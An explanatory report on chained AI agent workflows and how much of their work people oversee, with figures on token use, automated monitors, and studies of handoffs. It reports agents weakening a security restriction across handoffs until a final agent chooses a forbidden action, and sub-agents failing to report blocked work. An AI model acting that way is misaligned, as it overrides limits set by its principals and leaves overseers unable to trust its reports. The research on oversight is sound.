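# Chains of automated AI workflows that run with little human oversight

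## What does it mean for automated AI workflows to feed one another, and why does it worry people?

Companies increasingly connect AI systems so that one system's output becomes the next one's input. One program summarises customer complaints, another turns the summaries into a list of jobs, and a third carries out the jobs, perhaps without anyone reading the text in between. Software teams have gone furthest, and some now speak of "software factories". Connecting systems this way saves a lot of labour, but the worry is that people will lose track of what the work is for, fail to notice when it goes wrong, and be unable to stop or redirect it.

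### Tokens, agents and handoffs

These systems run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that are often only part of a word, and the companies that provide models bill by the token. On its own, a model only produces text. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can plan, act, observe the result and continue. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, does not count a system without this loop as an agent.

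Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a bug. The model plans to look for the file where the error arises and writes a search command. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then plans its next step. It may change a line, run the tests, get two failures and try something else. The loop continues until the tests pass or the model marks the job as finished.

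An automated workflow is a series of steps, some or all done by agents, that starts and runs without a person performing each step. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a typical case in which a language model summarises an incoming support email, works out what the customer wants and estimates the urgency, and the workflow flags the pressing cases and sets reminders. When the output of one workflow or agent is the input of the next, the two form a chain. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes a task, a summary or a result to another.

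### How one workflow feeds another

The simplest way for one automated workflow to feed another is delegation. An agent that splits up and assigns work is an orchestrator, and an agent that it starts to do part of the work is a sub-agent. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* gives the example of the company's coding tool, Claude Code, in which the main agent writes code itself while sub-agents search a large codebase or look into side questions in the background. Each sub-agent has its own context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once, and returns only a summary of its findings. The usual argument for dividing work this way is speed, but Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, thinks the larger gain is keeping detail out of the orchestrator's context, where every token competes for the model's attention. The orchestrator therefore leaves text unread by design,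 and a person who reads only its final report sees a summary of the sub-agents' summaries of the evidence.

Delegation can also take looser forms. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes an agent that writes a program, which runs many agents in the background and combines their results. In OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a customer-support agent can pass a request to a separate refund agent. The transfer appears to the model as a tool it may call, so the model decides when to hand over.

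Agents can also feed one another without exchanging messages, through files, tickets or databases that several of them read and write. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes a system of this kind at OpenAI. Engineers there could comfortably manage three to five sessions of the coding agent Codex at a time, but with more they forgot which session was doing what. So they connected the agents to the team's issue tracker, the list where software teams keep open tasks. Every open ticket now gets an agent that works until the ticket is done. The agents also file new tickets when they come across something worth improving. People can evaluate and schedule these tickets, but other agents pick up many of them, so one agent's suggestion becomes another's task without anyone having to plan the link. Reid and colleagues point out that agents working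 for different people in one organisation may interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

The remaining way to link workflows is through timers and events. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* explains how to save a prompt, along with code repositories and connected services, so that it runs on a schedule, on a call from another program, or on an event in GitHub, the site where many teams keep their code. One suggested use is to keep two sister software libraries, written in different programming languages, in sync. Whenever someone merges a change to one library, a routine rewrites the change for the other and proposes it there. That proposal is itself a GitHub event, so it could trigger another routine. Once a routine starts running, it does not stop to ask for approval.

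### A firm with five agents

A hypothetical software firm receives 600 support tickets a day. Agent A reads each ticket as it arrives and writes a summary into a database. Every evening a timer starts agent B, which reads the 600 summaries and files 40 proposed tasks in the issue tracker. Agent C writes a code change for each task, using sub-agents to search the code and run tests. Each finished change starts agent D, which checks and releases it. Agent E writes the release notes and answers the customers. Some customers reply, and their replies become new tickets for agent A.

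Two engineers are responsible for all of it. The firm is the agents' principal, meaning the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that is accountable for it, but in practice this accountability falls to the two engineers. Each task covers 15 tickets on average. When C starts on the code, it relies on B's interpretation of A's interpretation of what the customers wrote.

Real firms have built similar chains. Abnormal's *How we turn raw Customer Bug Reports into merged PRs* follows one ticket through the security company's system. A support engineer filed the bug at 08:48. By 09:02 the system had researched it and offered three possible fixes, and at 12:29 it posted a plan. A coding agent carried out the plan in under eight minutes. Two engineers approved the change, the second at 13:34, and it went into the codebase a minute later without anyone having edited the code. Since late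 April 2026, the system has researched more than 18,000 tickets and merged more than 360 changes. A person still has to approve every change that reaches production.

Other firms have dropped that approval. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* discusses StrongDM, a maker of access-management and security software, whose AI team announced in February 2026 that no person there writes or reviews the code. People write the specifications, choose the test scenarios and watch the scores. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, calls this a dark factory, after manufacturing plants that need no lighting because only robots work in them. Even where approval is still required, it can be cursory. In Sentry's *We have a Slopware Factory*, an engineer recounts approving an agent's low-risk deletion after barely looking at the code.

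### Three claims inside one worry

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that a human can supervise only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", and would outlaw large swarms. Whether ten is the right number depends a good deal on what supervising means. Abnormal's engineers, for example, decide what gets merged but do not perform or follow each step of every run. People tend to voice the worry about chains of automated workflows as a single claim, but it is easier to test as three, since any one of them can be true while the others are false.

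One claim is that nobody knows what the work is for. At the five-agent firm, an engineer might open one of the day's 40 changes and not be able to find out which customers wanted it, or why, even though the change could be correct and easy to reverse. Work without a reason does happen in practice. In Abnormal's first pilot, the system opened changes for 13 of 16 tickets, though at least 6 of the 16 needed no code change. People there noticed, and the research step now has to decide first whether a ticket needs code.

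Another worry is that nobody notices when the work goes wrong. Suppose agent A starts to summarise billing complaints as requests for new features. Both engineers know what the chain is for and could switch it off in a minute, but the 40 changes keep passing their tests. Anthropic warns users of its routines that a green mark beside a run means only that the session started and ended without an infrastructure error, so a run that failed at its task can get the same mark. Osmani describes the experience of Dex Horthy, co-founder of the company HumanLayer, with a fully automated code factory that ran for about four months while no one read the code. People could have stepped in at any time but saw no reason to, and it took painstaking manual debugging to find out what had gone wrong.

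The last claim is that nobody can stop or redirect the work. A single workflow is usually easy to stop. Anthropic's routines, for example, have a switch that pauses the schedule. A chain is harder to stop, because if the engineers pause agent B, agent C carries on through the tasks already in the tracker, and agent E's answers are already in customers' inboxes. When Kotliarskyi and colleagues moved from steering agents to assigning them tickets, they could no longer correct a run midway, and some results completely missed what was intended. They responded by adding tests and guardrails for later runs, so they still had control over the system though not over each run.

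Oversight is the ability of responsible people to see what agents do, understand it and intervene. Controllability is the degree to which people can observe, understand, stop, correct and undo what a system does, in time to matter. The three claims are logically separate, but one failure can easily lead to another, because an engineer who no longer knows what a change was meant to achieve is less likely to notice that it failed. Oversight can also weaken with use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how watching agents degrades the person who does it.

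### Unread automation is old

An experienced engineer might not find this worrying, because computers have done work for decades without anyone reading the results. Scheduled jobs back up databases overnight, payroll systems pay staff, and data pipelines, which are programs that move records between systems and convert them on the way, handle millions of rows that no one ever looks at. People automate this work so that they don't have to read it all, and nobody thinks a bank is out of control because no clerk reads each transfer.

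A large number of unread tokens doesn't show much by itself either. The software researcher Martin Monperrus gives an illustrative case in which someone types a request of about 10 tokens, gets back an answer of about 200, and pays for 47,210. Standing instructions make up some 2,000 of these, and the agent's commands and their output some 5,000. The other 40,000 are repeats, because the software resends the whole history to the model at every turn of the loop. More than 99 per cent of the tokens billed are text that the person neither typed nor saw as an answer, but they still got the fix they asked for.

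The objection is right that people also left ordinary automation unread, but they could do so because its code let them predict fairly well what it would do. Agents are harder to predict for several reasons.

Automated AI workflows pass free-form language from step to step, which makes missing information hard to detect. A data pipeline passes records with fixed fields, so a simple check can catch an empty one. Reid and colleagues give the example of an AI insurance agent that passes on a claim number, a policy number, a date and an amount instead of a paragraph, which could omit the date and still read well. If agent A drops the words "only on the old version" when summarizing a ticket, agent B receives a clean summary, and a format check won't detect the omission.

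AI agents have an open-ended set of possible actions, whereas a payroll job can do only what its programmer wrote. Osmani contrasts two ways of having an agent fix a bug. In one, a fixed flowchart returns the work to the repair step when a test fails and lets only an approved change through. In the other, the model chooses which problem to work on, which tests to run, if any, and when the job is done. Kotliarskyi and colleagues began with something like the flowchart, found it too restrictive for what the models could do, and now give their agents objectives instead. In practice, the limit is then what the agent can access. A new Anthropic routine can use and write to every service its owner has connected, unless the owner removes some.

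Their behaviour also varies from run to run. An ordinary program given the same input and data will normally do the same thing, so passing a test once is good evidence that it will pass again. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in wording as one way language models are unreliable. The Sentry engineer gives an agent short, loosely worded tasks, sometimes gets good work and sometimes "utter garbage", and finds this odd in something people call a factory. The programmer Armin Ronacher sees software made this way as becoming less like a deterministic machine and more like an organism.

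All of these are differences of degree, and many designers reduce them with fixed formats, flowcharts and narrow permissions. Reid and colleagues, who talked with a selection of companies, reported in August 2026 that businesses rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. The customer-facing systems they heard about often had one agent active at a time and passed along the whole original request. A chain like that is close to ordinary automation, and most of the reasons for trusting ordinary automation still apply. Other builders are less careful. Tang and colleagues examined 6,003 public workflows on the automation platform n8n and found that only 2.78 per cent had a detectable human approval step before an outside action. At the five-agent firm, A and B write prose, C chooses its own path through the code, and a second run of B on the same 600 tickets could produce a different 40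 tasks.

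## How much AI use now runs without a person reading it?

There seems to be no direct count of how much AI output goes unread. Model providers count tokens for billing and can often guess whether a program or a person sent a request, but they can't see whether anybody read the reply. Published figures instead measure how much traffic comes from agents, or how often a person appears to be involved in what an agent does. It is fairly clear from these figures that a growing share of AI use happens with nobody following each step, but it is much harder to say how much of it nobody looks at even afterwards.

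### Agent tokens and human tokens

The figure that people repeat most comes from OpenRouter, a gateway that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, agents on OpenRouter were using 7.3 trillion tokens in August 2026 and people 1.4 trillion, six months after agents first took the lead. The gap has widened since. Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, puts agents at about 131 trillion tokens a week by late September and people at 18 trillion, roughly seven to one, in OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*. (The August numbers look tiny beside these because they are almost certainly daily averages, though some accounts gave them as weekly totals.)

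OpenRouter labels each API key, the credential that identifies a customer's program, as agentic, mixed or human. It scores keys on seven signals, including how often the requests call tools, how many turns they run to and how long the gaps between them are. It has not published the weights, and the mixed group grew almost fivefold over the same six months, so the size of the agents' lead depends partly on where that group belongs. The label also describes only the sender, not whether anyone reads the output. An engineer who watches a coding agent all afternoon and reads every change would probably generate agentic traffic, and so would the five-agent firm, where nobody reads most of the output.

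Repetition distorts the comparison more. Most of what agents send is the history of their own run, repeated at every step, as in Monperrus's example. Providers cache the processed history and charge much less for reading it again. *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* (Mboizi, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $4.00 per million input tokens, or $0.40 if they are cached. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter, put the cached share of agent tokens at more than 85 per cent. The newsletter *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* gives Walker's own figure as roughly 70 per cent.

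Without cached tokens, the agents' 7.3 trillion falls to between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion. The total for people was 1.4 trillion, which also includes some repeated text. So agents and people may have put about the same amount of new text through OpenRouter in August. New text is the better measure of what goes unread, since nobody expects a person to reread a conversation at every step. The newsletter also roughly estimates that agents' bills were about twice those of people.

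OpenRouter handles only about 1 per cent of the world's use of language models, and its customers are mostly developers. Its traffic leaves out people who chat in ChatGPT's own app and companies that buy directly from a model provider. SaaStr treats the traffic as a fair proxy for global trends because half of it comes from outside the United States, but the mix of customers is a bigger problem than their location.

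Other figures point in the same direction. The payments company Stripe told Fortune (2026) that 70 per cent of the commands it receives to fetch data through its API, the interface that other programs use, come from agents. In September 2025 Claims Journal (2025) reported Anthropic's finding that 77 per cent of companies' use of Claude through its API followed patterns of automation, often the delegation of a full task. Anthropic's next report in the series found less automation in its chat app, where people worked with Claude in just over half of conversations. Handing over whole tasks is therefore already normal where programs call the model, and was normal before agents overtook people on OpenRouter.

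### Why a token count is so hard to interpret

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models from 2025 on 500 real software bugs, four times each, with no human help. An average run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. Nearly all of the difference was input, because an agent rereads its history at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, a command and its output, and the agent takes 30 steps. It reads 30,000 tokens at the last step and 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 465,000 over the whole run, of which only 30,000 are new. If it takes 60 steps instead, the total nearly quadruples.

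Bai and colleagues found that rereading was the largest cost at every stage of the work for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they examined most closely, even with the discount for cached text. By contrast, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found that in 2,700 runs of the Chinese model Kimi K3, output made up 2.7 per cent of the tokens but 51.1 per cent of the cost. The split depends on the provider's prices and on how much text is read from the cache, so token counts are an unreliable guide even to cost.

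One run could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task, and on average the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. A model's output varies from run to run, and an early choice about which file to open can change the rest of the run. Bai and colleagues found that the expensive runs repeatedly viewed and re-edited the same files. Success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 bugs that none of them fixed than on the bugs that all of them fixed, in one case about two million more. The researchers think this is probably because models can't reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop.

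The researchers also asked the agents to predict their own token use. Each agent could look around the code and run preliminary commands before estimating, but could not attempt the fix. The best correlation between predicted and actual tokens was 0.39, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none, and the agents consistently guessed too low. Input was usually harder to predict than output. That makes sense, because input depends on which files the agent opens and how many times it goes round the loop, which it learns only by doing the work. Human experts' ratings of bug difficulty didn't closely track token use either.

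Smékal found that a single trial run costing 11 cents could be used to predict a task's cost under other descriptions and settings with a typical error of 36 per cent, compared with 161 per cent when extrapolating from other tasks alone. Smékal also found that cutting the task description down to a short account of what the user wanted raised the cost by 29.7 per cent on average, and by 115 per cent on one of the five tasks.

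At the five-agent firm, agent B could raise agent C's bill just by writing vaguer tasks. A 30 per cent rise would be hard to notice on any one task, because two identical runs ordinarily differ by about that much. Over 40 tasks it should show up in the day's total, but the total would look the same after a day of harder bugs.

### What one provider can see of its customers' agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is probably the best attempt so far to measure human involvement. It draws on two sources. Data from the company's public API cover thousands of customers, but only as separate tool calls, the individual actions in which an agent runs a command, edits a file or sends a message. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it is Anthropic's own product, but nearly all of those sessions are programming.

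Claude classified 998,481 tool calls sampled from the API, using the context around each call. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls.

The 73 per cent is an upper bound. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes mistook human-written text that the agent was processing for a person's involvement. Agent A's calls might well be counted as involving a human for this reason, because customers wrote every ticket it reads, although neither engineer sees the calls. Taken at face value, the study implies that at least a quarter of the calls had no person involved as they happened. A person may still have read some of that work later, since staff at Anthropic's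 customers can review the finished work where Anthropic can't observe it.

People were also less involved in harder work, taking part in 67 per cent of calls for the most complex goals compared with 87 per cent for the simplest. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also bring the harder tasks.

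The 0.8 per cent figure is reassuring about single actions but much less so about chains. If agent A writes a misleading summary into the database, the call counts as reversible because anyone can overwrite the summary. But correcting it the next day won't undo what later agents have already done with it.

The researchers measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed. The longest runs, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened slightly as the number of users doubled. The growth didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that it came partly from people getting used to leaving the agent alone. Run time is a rough measure, though, because a faster model or several sub-agents working at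 once can do more in less time.

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom and also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act with no manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among new users to around 9 per cent among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and intervening when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that experienced users may simply take on harder work that needs more correction. All these figures come from interactive sessions, in which someone has started the agent and is at least nominally present, so they don't cover routines that start on a timer at night with nobody there to interrupt them.

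The study's most important limitation for chains, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that it cannot reliably join separate API requests into sessions. If the five-agent firm ran on Claude, Anthropic would see 600 summaries, a list of tasks and many file searches, with nothing to show that one led to another. Only the firm could connect them, provided it kept the right records.

Since then Anthropic has changed the default in Claude Code. Until August 2026 the tool asked for permission before each action unless the user chose otherwise. From 14 August, an automated classifier decides by default in new sessions on most individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking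 the user. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic argues that the old prompts had become a formality, since users approved 97 per cent of them and a quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skipped the checks. In the company's own tests, the classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did, though Anthropic says it doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so many people evidently do still read those.

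### What the laboratories report about their own work

AI companies are probably the heaviest users of their own agents, and Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but an engineer who spends as long on review as in 2024 now has an eighth of the time for each line. An automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up.

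In September Anthropic followed with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports its finding that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, "led" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least collaborative, but none of it was fully autonomous, so a person was nominally responsible throughout.

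The index has obvious weaknesses. Anthropic built it from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk. Outside checks are also limited. The evaluation group METR had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

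The same disclosure provides the best available evidence of how much a person reads. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action for problems, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system reviews the records afterwards. It flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, roughly 100,000 a week, for more automated review, and about 50 a week go to a person. This implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which a person sees about one in every one to two million through this process. Engineers also look at what their own agents produce, so total human reading must be higher, but Anthropic's safety checks clearly don't depend on people reading most of the text.

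### What a bill leaves out

OpenAI's researchers now each use around $600 worth of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. A bill for that would show how much text the models processed and at what price. Anthropic's API, for instance, divides the cost of each step into new input, output, cache writes and cache reads, none of which shows who wanted the work or why.

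Some companies nevertheless treated the total as a sign of productivity. Uber encouraged its staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known in the industry as tokenmaxxing, and spent its annual AI budget in four months. It then capped spending. Accenture told employees to stop using AI for basic tasks, after non-engineers had driven up the bill with jobs such as turning PDFs into slides. Uber's caps limit only the amount of use, while Accenture was judging whether the work was worth doing, which a token total doesn't measure.

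One could reasonably argue that cost controls are enough. A loop that achieves nothing still costs money, so someone in finance will eventually ask about it. A hard spending cap stops a runaway process even when nobody understands what the process was doing, which few other safeguards can do. The sums are also large enough to attract attention. Walker's figures imply that weekly spending on OpenRouter rose from about $400,000 in January 2025 to about $23 million in late September 2026, even though the average price per million tokens fell from $0.77 to $0.14.

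A pointless run can cost less than the engineer's time needed to find it. Smékal's runs typically cost between 12 and 56 cents, depending on how much reasoning the model did. If each of agent C's 40 daily tasks cost 56 cents, the total would be about $22 a day, and if half of the tasks were pointless, the firm would waste about $11. Paying an engineer to find out which half would cost more than that. Smékal's tasks were small ones on a cheap model, and work in a large codebase can cost far more, but finding the waste will often still cost more than the waste itself.

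Caps also have to be set well above the predicted cost, because costs vary so much. Smékal calculates that even after a trial run, a budget has to be 1.9 times the predicted cost to cover 90 per cent of cases, so a run that uses 50 per cent more than it needs would usually stay under the cap. Some failures also add no cost, since Agent A uses about as many tokens to mislabel a billing complaint as to label it correctly.

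## How does the original purpose get lost between agents?

At the five-agent firm, only agent A reads the customers' tickets, and each later agent receives only what the previous one wrote. The purpose of a task can get lost this way without any agent making an obvious mistake. One agent may leave out a detail that looks minor, and the next may mention a firm limit only in passing. After a few summaries, the text can still read well even though the original purpose is missing.

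### What the sender leaves out

A sub-agent starts with only the instructions its orchestrator wrote. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) developed a way to count how often those instructions lack something essential. They had seven language models build AI agents for business tasks, such as checking documents for policy breaches. An orchestrator interviewed a simulated customer, then passed the programming to a sub-agent. The orchestrator had been told that attached documents would arrive in a field called "file_data". In one build, it told the sub-agent that the input might include files but left out the field's name. The sub-agent tried three plausible names, all wrong, so the finished contract reviewer never received a contract.

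In 29 of the 292 builds that produced code (9.9 per cent), the orchestrator had the field name but didn't pass it on in time. Of these, 24 came from the document-checking task, where builds that lost the name scored 0.18 on average and the rest scored 0.44. The real rate of loss is probably higher, because a dropped business rule or customer's remark is much harder to search for than a field name.

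Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field name. GPT-OSS-120B, a much weaker open model, lost it in 8 of the 18 builds that needed it, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in 4 of 18. Better models evidently help a lot, at least with a detail this specific. A missing field name breaks the program, so somebody will eventually notice it. But if the orchestrator leaves out the reason for a task, the sub-agent can still produce working code, so the omission may go unnoticed.

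Information also gets lost on the way back from sub-agents. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an orchestrator that sends a sub-agent to the World Bank's website for GDP growth figures. The site blocks automated visitors, but the sub-agent doesn't report this, so the orchestrator keeps sending requests that fail for the same reason. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) covers a run with 554 workers in which reporting back was optional. Ninety-eight workers sent nothing back, so they looked the same as workers that had found nothing. About half of the 554 stopped at exactly their step limit, so some of the silent ones may have run out of steps.

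A tool call can similarly be authorised without serving the user's purpose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a request passing through several agents. The orchestrator summarises what the user wants and gives a sub-agent part of the summary. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool accepts the call because the credential is valid, although nothing in the call shows whether the user would have agreed to it.

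### From "must" to "maybe"

Agents can also pass a limit along at every handoff and keep mentioning it after it has stopped affecting what they do. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this constraint drift.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this in August with invented office tasks. In one, a company wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the security team hasn't approved sharing it. A reviewing agent reads the full policy and reports that the approval is missing. A model then writes a handoff to another agent, which decides what to do without seeing the policy. In the researchers' example, the handoff called the approval a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The last agent acknowledged the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

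The main experiment had 1,296 runs across six model configurations. Every run began with a correct review, so whatever went wrong afterwards came from the handoff or from the agent that read it. The researchers then compared different ways of writing the handoff:

| What the handoff did with the restriction | Restriction lost its force | Last agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on in full | 0% | 0% |
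| Shortened it but kept its set fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it over several simulated steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Summarising over several steps weakened nearly every restriction, but it led to about half as many forbidden actions as leaving the approval to the next agent. Counting only forbidden actions would therefore have missed most of the restrictions that were weakened in handoffs.

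These percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary handoffs go wrong. The researchers designed most of the rewriting styles to put pressure on the restriction, and they told the last agent to trust the handoff and not to let mere caveats stop it. Results also varied widely between models. In a smaller check on further models, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning weakened the restriction in 2.9 per cent of runs and never chose a forbidden action. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, also without extended reasoning, weakened it in 70.4 per cent of its runs in the main experiment. The experiment does show that later agents may not act on a correct finding made early in a chain.

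Models may stop obeying prohibitions sooner than instructions to do something. Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials for *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, in which 12 models worked through a long troubleshooting conversation under eight formatting rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 per cent of trials at turn 5 but only 33 per cent at turn 16, yet it always included a required incident number. Someone who checked only for the incident number would have concluded that the model was still following its instructions.

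The evidence for a general law is thin. Compliance fell most steeply for one rule, and most of the other prohibitions held up well. The pattern appeared in three of the four models for which Gamage logged each rule separately, while Google's Gemma 4 31B almost never broke any rule. The trials also used single conversations with no handoffs. Gamage mainly blames the growing amount of text between the rule and the reply, but can't rule out that models copy their own earlier output. Copying would help a model keep including a required number, because the number appears in its earlier replies, but obeying a ban on bullet points leaves nothing to copy. If copying is part of the explanation, handoffs should make the problem worse, because summaries of finished work list what agents did and rarely what they avoided.

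### Notes written from earlier notes

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured what a chain loses when each agent bases its note on the one before. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the player has to work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Agents that knew nothing about the rules failed, while agents given a 300-character statement of them almost always succeeded, so a note of that length could hold everything an agent needed.

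Liu then compared a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played once and left a 300-character note for the next. The starting situation changed each time, so only the rules were worth passing on. All six models learned less in the chain. For four models, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did on its fourth attempt, and the other two did worse.

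Liu looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time in the ten worlds where each model lost most. A fresh agent with the complete record of earlier attempts did about as well as the agent that had played them, so changing agents did not itself cause the loss. Liu also let the writer of each note read the complete record, while the next agent still received only 300 characters. This recovered 70 per cent of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, so most of their loss came from basing notes on earlier notes. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, recovered only 40 per cent, apparently because it was also worse at summarising a full record.

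Liu's explanation is that a note holds only what its writer has already worked out. If noticing a rule takes several attempts, no single agent has seen enough to state it, and the observations that would have revealed it are lost after each attempt. The same could happen at the firm. Suppose 15 tickets report a crash that occurs only on the old version of the software. Agent A handles the tickets one at a time, so the version number looks like clutter and A may drop it from its summary. Agent B sees all the summaries together and could have spotted the pattern if they had included the version numbers.

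The worlds are small and artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that the size of the loss carries over to real work. The agents also had to discover the rules, whereas customers usually state what they want. The chain lost only 0.03 marks out of five in simple worlds, which GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two attempts.

### A formula for the loss

Even a small chance of losing the purpose at each handoff adds up over a long chain. Suppose each handoff keeps the purpose intact with probability 1 − e, regardless of what happened at the others. Then k handoffs keep it with probability (1 − e)^k, and the share lost is 1 − (1 − e)^k. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, take e = 0.03, which gives a loss of 14.1 per cent after five handoffs and 26.3 per cent after ten.

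A ticket at the firm goes through four handoffs, from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. With the same 3 per cent chance of losing the purpose at each handoff, about 35 of the day's 600 tickets (5.9 per cent) have lost it by the time C starts on the code, and about 69 (11.5 per cent) by the time E answers the customers. If C also briefs a sub-agent and takes back its result, there are six handoffs, and about 100 tickets lose their purpose.

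The formula is useful for showing that small losses add up, but it is wrong in several ways. One is that losses are not independent. After agent B, each task carries 15 tickets, so one bad task loses 15 customers' purposes at once. The firm would see many good days and a few bad ones, even if the formula got the average right. And if agent A always drops version numbers, it will lose the purpose of every ticket that depends on one and none of the others.

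*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) provides good evidence on how losses accumulate, though for documents and not for purposes. It reports tests of 19 models on work documents from 52 fields. Each model made a change and then reversed it, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense and merging the files again, so a perfect editor would end up with the original. After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models of the time had lost or corrupted about 25 per cent of the content on average, and the average for all 19 was about 50 per cent.

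About 80 per cent of the total damage came from rare, large failures, in which a model that had got through some round trips almost perfectly lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Scores after the first round trip were also a poor guide to final scores. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100 after the first trip. If every later trip had lost the same share, both would have finished near 40, but GPT-5 finished at 48.3 and Kimi at 64.1.

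Newer models probably do better, since the scores of OpenAI's models on this test rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in sixteen months. Seventeen of the 19 models could edit Python code with almost no loss, but losses were far greater in prose and unusual formats. This suggests that agent C's code is less of a worry for the firm than the prose that A and B write.

The formula also has no term for repair. In Liu's chains with GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was right in one note was right in the next 89 per cent of the time. That makes e about 0.11 for each fact, and without repair fewer than half of the facts would survive seven handoffs. But a missing fact turned up in the next note 14 per cent of the time, because every agent also played the game for itself. Losses and repairs balance when the share of correct facts, p, satisfies 0.11 × p = 0.14 × (1 − p), which gives p = 0.56. The measured share rose to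 about 50 per cent and stayed there, fairly close to this estimate. So a chain whose agents keep seeing new evidence can settle at a steady level of accuracy. Agent C sees little new evidence of what the customers wanted, though, and the most likely source of repair is a complaint after the release.

A chain can lose some parts of a purpose and keep others. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, after several steps of summarizing, 86.1 per cent of handoffs no longer made clear that the action was blocked, 88.9 per cent had lost who could approve it, and 54.2 per cent had lost the safe alternative. An engineer at the firm might find a change that does what the customers asked for, but no record of which customers asked or why.

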